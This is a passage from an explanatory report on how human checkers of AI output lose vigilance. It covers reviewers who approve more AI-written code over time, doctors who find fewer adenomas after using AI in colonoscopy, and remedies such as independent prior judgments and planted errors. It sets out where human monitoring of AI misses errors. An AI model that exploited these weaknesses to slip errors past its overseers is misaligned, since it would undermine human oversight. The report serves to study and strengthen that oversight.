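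Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of that difference is probably repair time. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than people with less.

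A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, a model that visibly fails once a month will not keep its checkers alert.

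*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar change over several months of real work by 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of people's reviews to 42.4% in the last, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period.

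Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the code's quality. If the agents improved, the reviewers may have been right to approve more and comment less. The researchers think habituation fits the evidence better, because comments fell most among reviewers whose approvals rose, but better code could produce the same pattern. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a change in reviewers' behavior over time, but not the expected decline in the language of their reviews.

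### Losing skills

The best-known evidence that AI can erode professional skill is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. It covered four centers in Poland that introduced AI for finding polyps at the end of 2021. The Hospitalist explains that the centers then randomly assigned colonoscopies to take place with or without AI. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous:

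| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centers introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterward, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterward, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Doctors who lose this skill would probably also find fewer of the adenomas that the AI misses.

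Random assignment began only after the centers introduced AI, so the comparison with the earlier period isn't randomized. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned that factors other than AI could explain the drop. Workload could be one, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Detection was also lower than before in the colonoscopies that used AI, which would be surprising if doctors' dependence on AI were the only change.

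The drop was larger at centers with higher initial detection rates, which the researchers did not expect. This could mean that skilled doctors are also vulnerable. But some of those centers may have had high rates partly by luck, in which case their rates would probably have fallen anyway.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after the researchers removed it. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and other factors.

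Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. Their trial can't rule out a modest lasting loss, since its confidence interval for experienced doctors extends to a fall from about 28% to 23%.

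AI may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI did better in the colonoscopies they later performed. But the study used past records from only six doctors, who may have differed in other ways.

### Judging before seeing the model's answer

If a checker writes down an answer before seeing the model's, the model can't influence that answer. Suppose the model is right on 95% of two-option questions, the checker is right on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, they would disagree on 230, including 40 of the model's 50 errors. The model would be right in the other 190 disagreements, so the checker should treat a disagreement as a reason to look again, not to overrule the model. In practice, people and models often make the same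 mistakes, so the checker would expose fewer than 40 errors.

Writing down an answer first does not solve the problem by itself. Participants in the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues gave their own estimates before reading GPT-4's answer, but still did no better than if they had always accepted it. Berger and colleagues found that people can also stick to their first answer, so the procedure may work better if someone else settles the disagreement.

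Seeing the model's answer first can also affect people's judgment. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions about which an AI model was unsure. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance. Hiding the answers would therefore have deprived these people of useful help without clearly protecting them from errors. The experiment did not test having people record their own judgment before seeing the answers, which might keep that judgment independent while still giving them the model's help.

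### Planting known errors

A checker's detection rate is usually unknown, because nobody knows how many errors the checker missed. One way to measure it is to plant errors and count how many the checker finds. Airports already do this with software called Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Screeners learn afterward that the threat was artificial. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training.

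Suppose an editor plants 20 errors in a batch of AI-written reports, and the checker finds 12 of them along with 6 real errors. The checker's detection rate is about 12/20, or 60%. If the same rate applies to the real errors, the batch contained about

6/0.6 = 10

real errors, and about 4 remain. With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is rough. A detection rate anywhere from about 39% to 78% is consistent with finding 12 of 20, which would put the number of real errors between about 8 and 15, before allowing for luck in finding the 6. With 200 planted errors and 120 found, the range narrows to between 9 and 11. The editor must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before anyone uses the reports.

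The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, which becomes less likely as models improve. An editor can change a date in seconds, but a good model rarely gets a date wrong. It may instead leave out a relevant study or use a theorem that doesn't quite apply, and it takes an expert to devise convincing errors of that kind.

Suppose a later model makes only 5 errors in a similar batch, but they are so subtle that the checker finds just 1. The checker still finds 12 of the 20 planted errors, so the editor estimates that there were fewer than 2 real errors and that less than 1 remains. In fact 4 remain, as many as before. Planting copies of real errors that earlier checkers missed would help, but those errors come from past models, and the newest model may fail in ways that nobody has discovered yet.

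Planting errors can also make people better at finding them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T that appeared in 10% of images. In some sessions, they mixed in extra images that all contained a T and showed the students where it was after each one. The students then found more of the other Ts, with almost no change in false alarms. In a later version with two kinds of target, planting raised the share of targets people found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

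When students searched for both Ts and Os but every planted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking suggested that the planted Ts drew their attention toward similar shapes. A checker who practices on planted wrong dates may therefore become better at finding wrong dates but no better at noticing a flawed argument.

Planting errors seems to help mainly by making errors feel more common. If 10,000 outputs contain 10 real errors, adding 500 outputs with planted errors raises the share with an error from 0.1% to almost 5% and adds about 5% more reading. The detection rate measured this way is for a checker who expects errors, and it may fall if the planting stops.

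Results outside the simplest tasks are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into a breast screening test did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. Having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly did not help.

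### Feedback, practice and time without AI

Feedback on every decision can make checkers miss more errors. When errors are rare, nearly all feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues found that people who received feedback after each image shifted further toward reporting no target than people who received no feedback. Feedback on planted errors avoids this problem because it draws attention to what the checker might have missed.

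Showing people their results after a set of tasks may also help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed before giving them three more. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, though their confidence barely changed. All participants saw their results, so some of the gain may have come from practice, which also seems to have helped the raters in the Google DeepMind study. A third of the tasks had hidden defects, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would stay careful for months while finding nothing.

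General warnings seem less dependable. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning led people to adopt less of an AI system's bias. But warnings in several places on the screen did not prevent over-reliance in the DeepMind study. Specific feedback may be more useful because it shows people what they overlooked.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too much AI-written code, and having a second person inspect some of the work of anyone who approves many changes in a row, but they tested neither idea. New reviewers approve less, but this doesn't show that they catch more errors, and rotation could replace people who know the code well with people who don't. A team could compare how many errors new and long-serving reviewers catch by planting the same errors for both groups.

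Regular work without AI might preserve skills, but the colonoscopy studies only weakly support this. The Norwegian doctors performed about as well after they stopped using AI as they had before. In Poland, however, doctors still did 47% of colonoscopies without AI after their centers introduced it, and detection in those colonoscopies fell. If AI caused that fall, doing almost half of the work unaided was not enough to prevent it.

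These remedies all take time and money, and a better model leaves fewer errors for them to catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, which found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. Employers may therefore have to pay more for each error caught, and will probably pay it only where a missed error would be very damaging.
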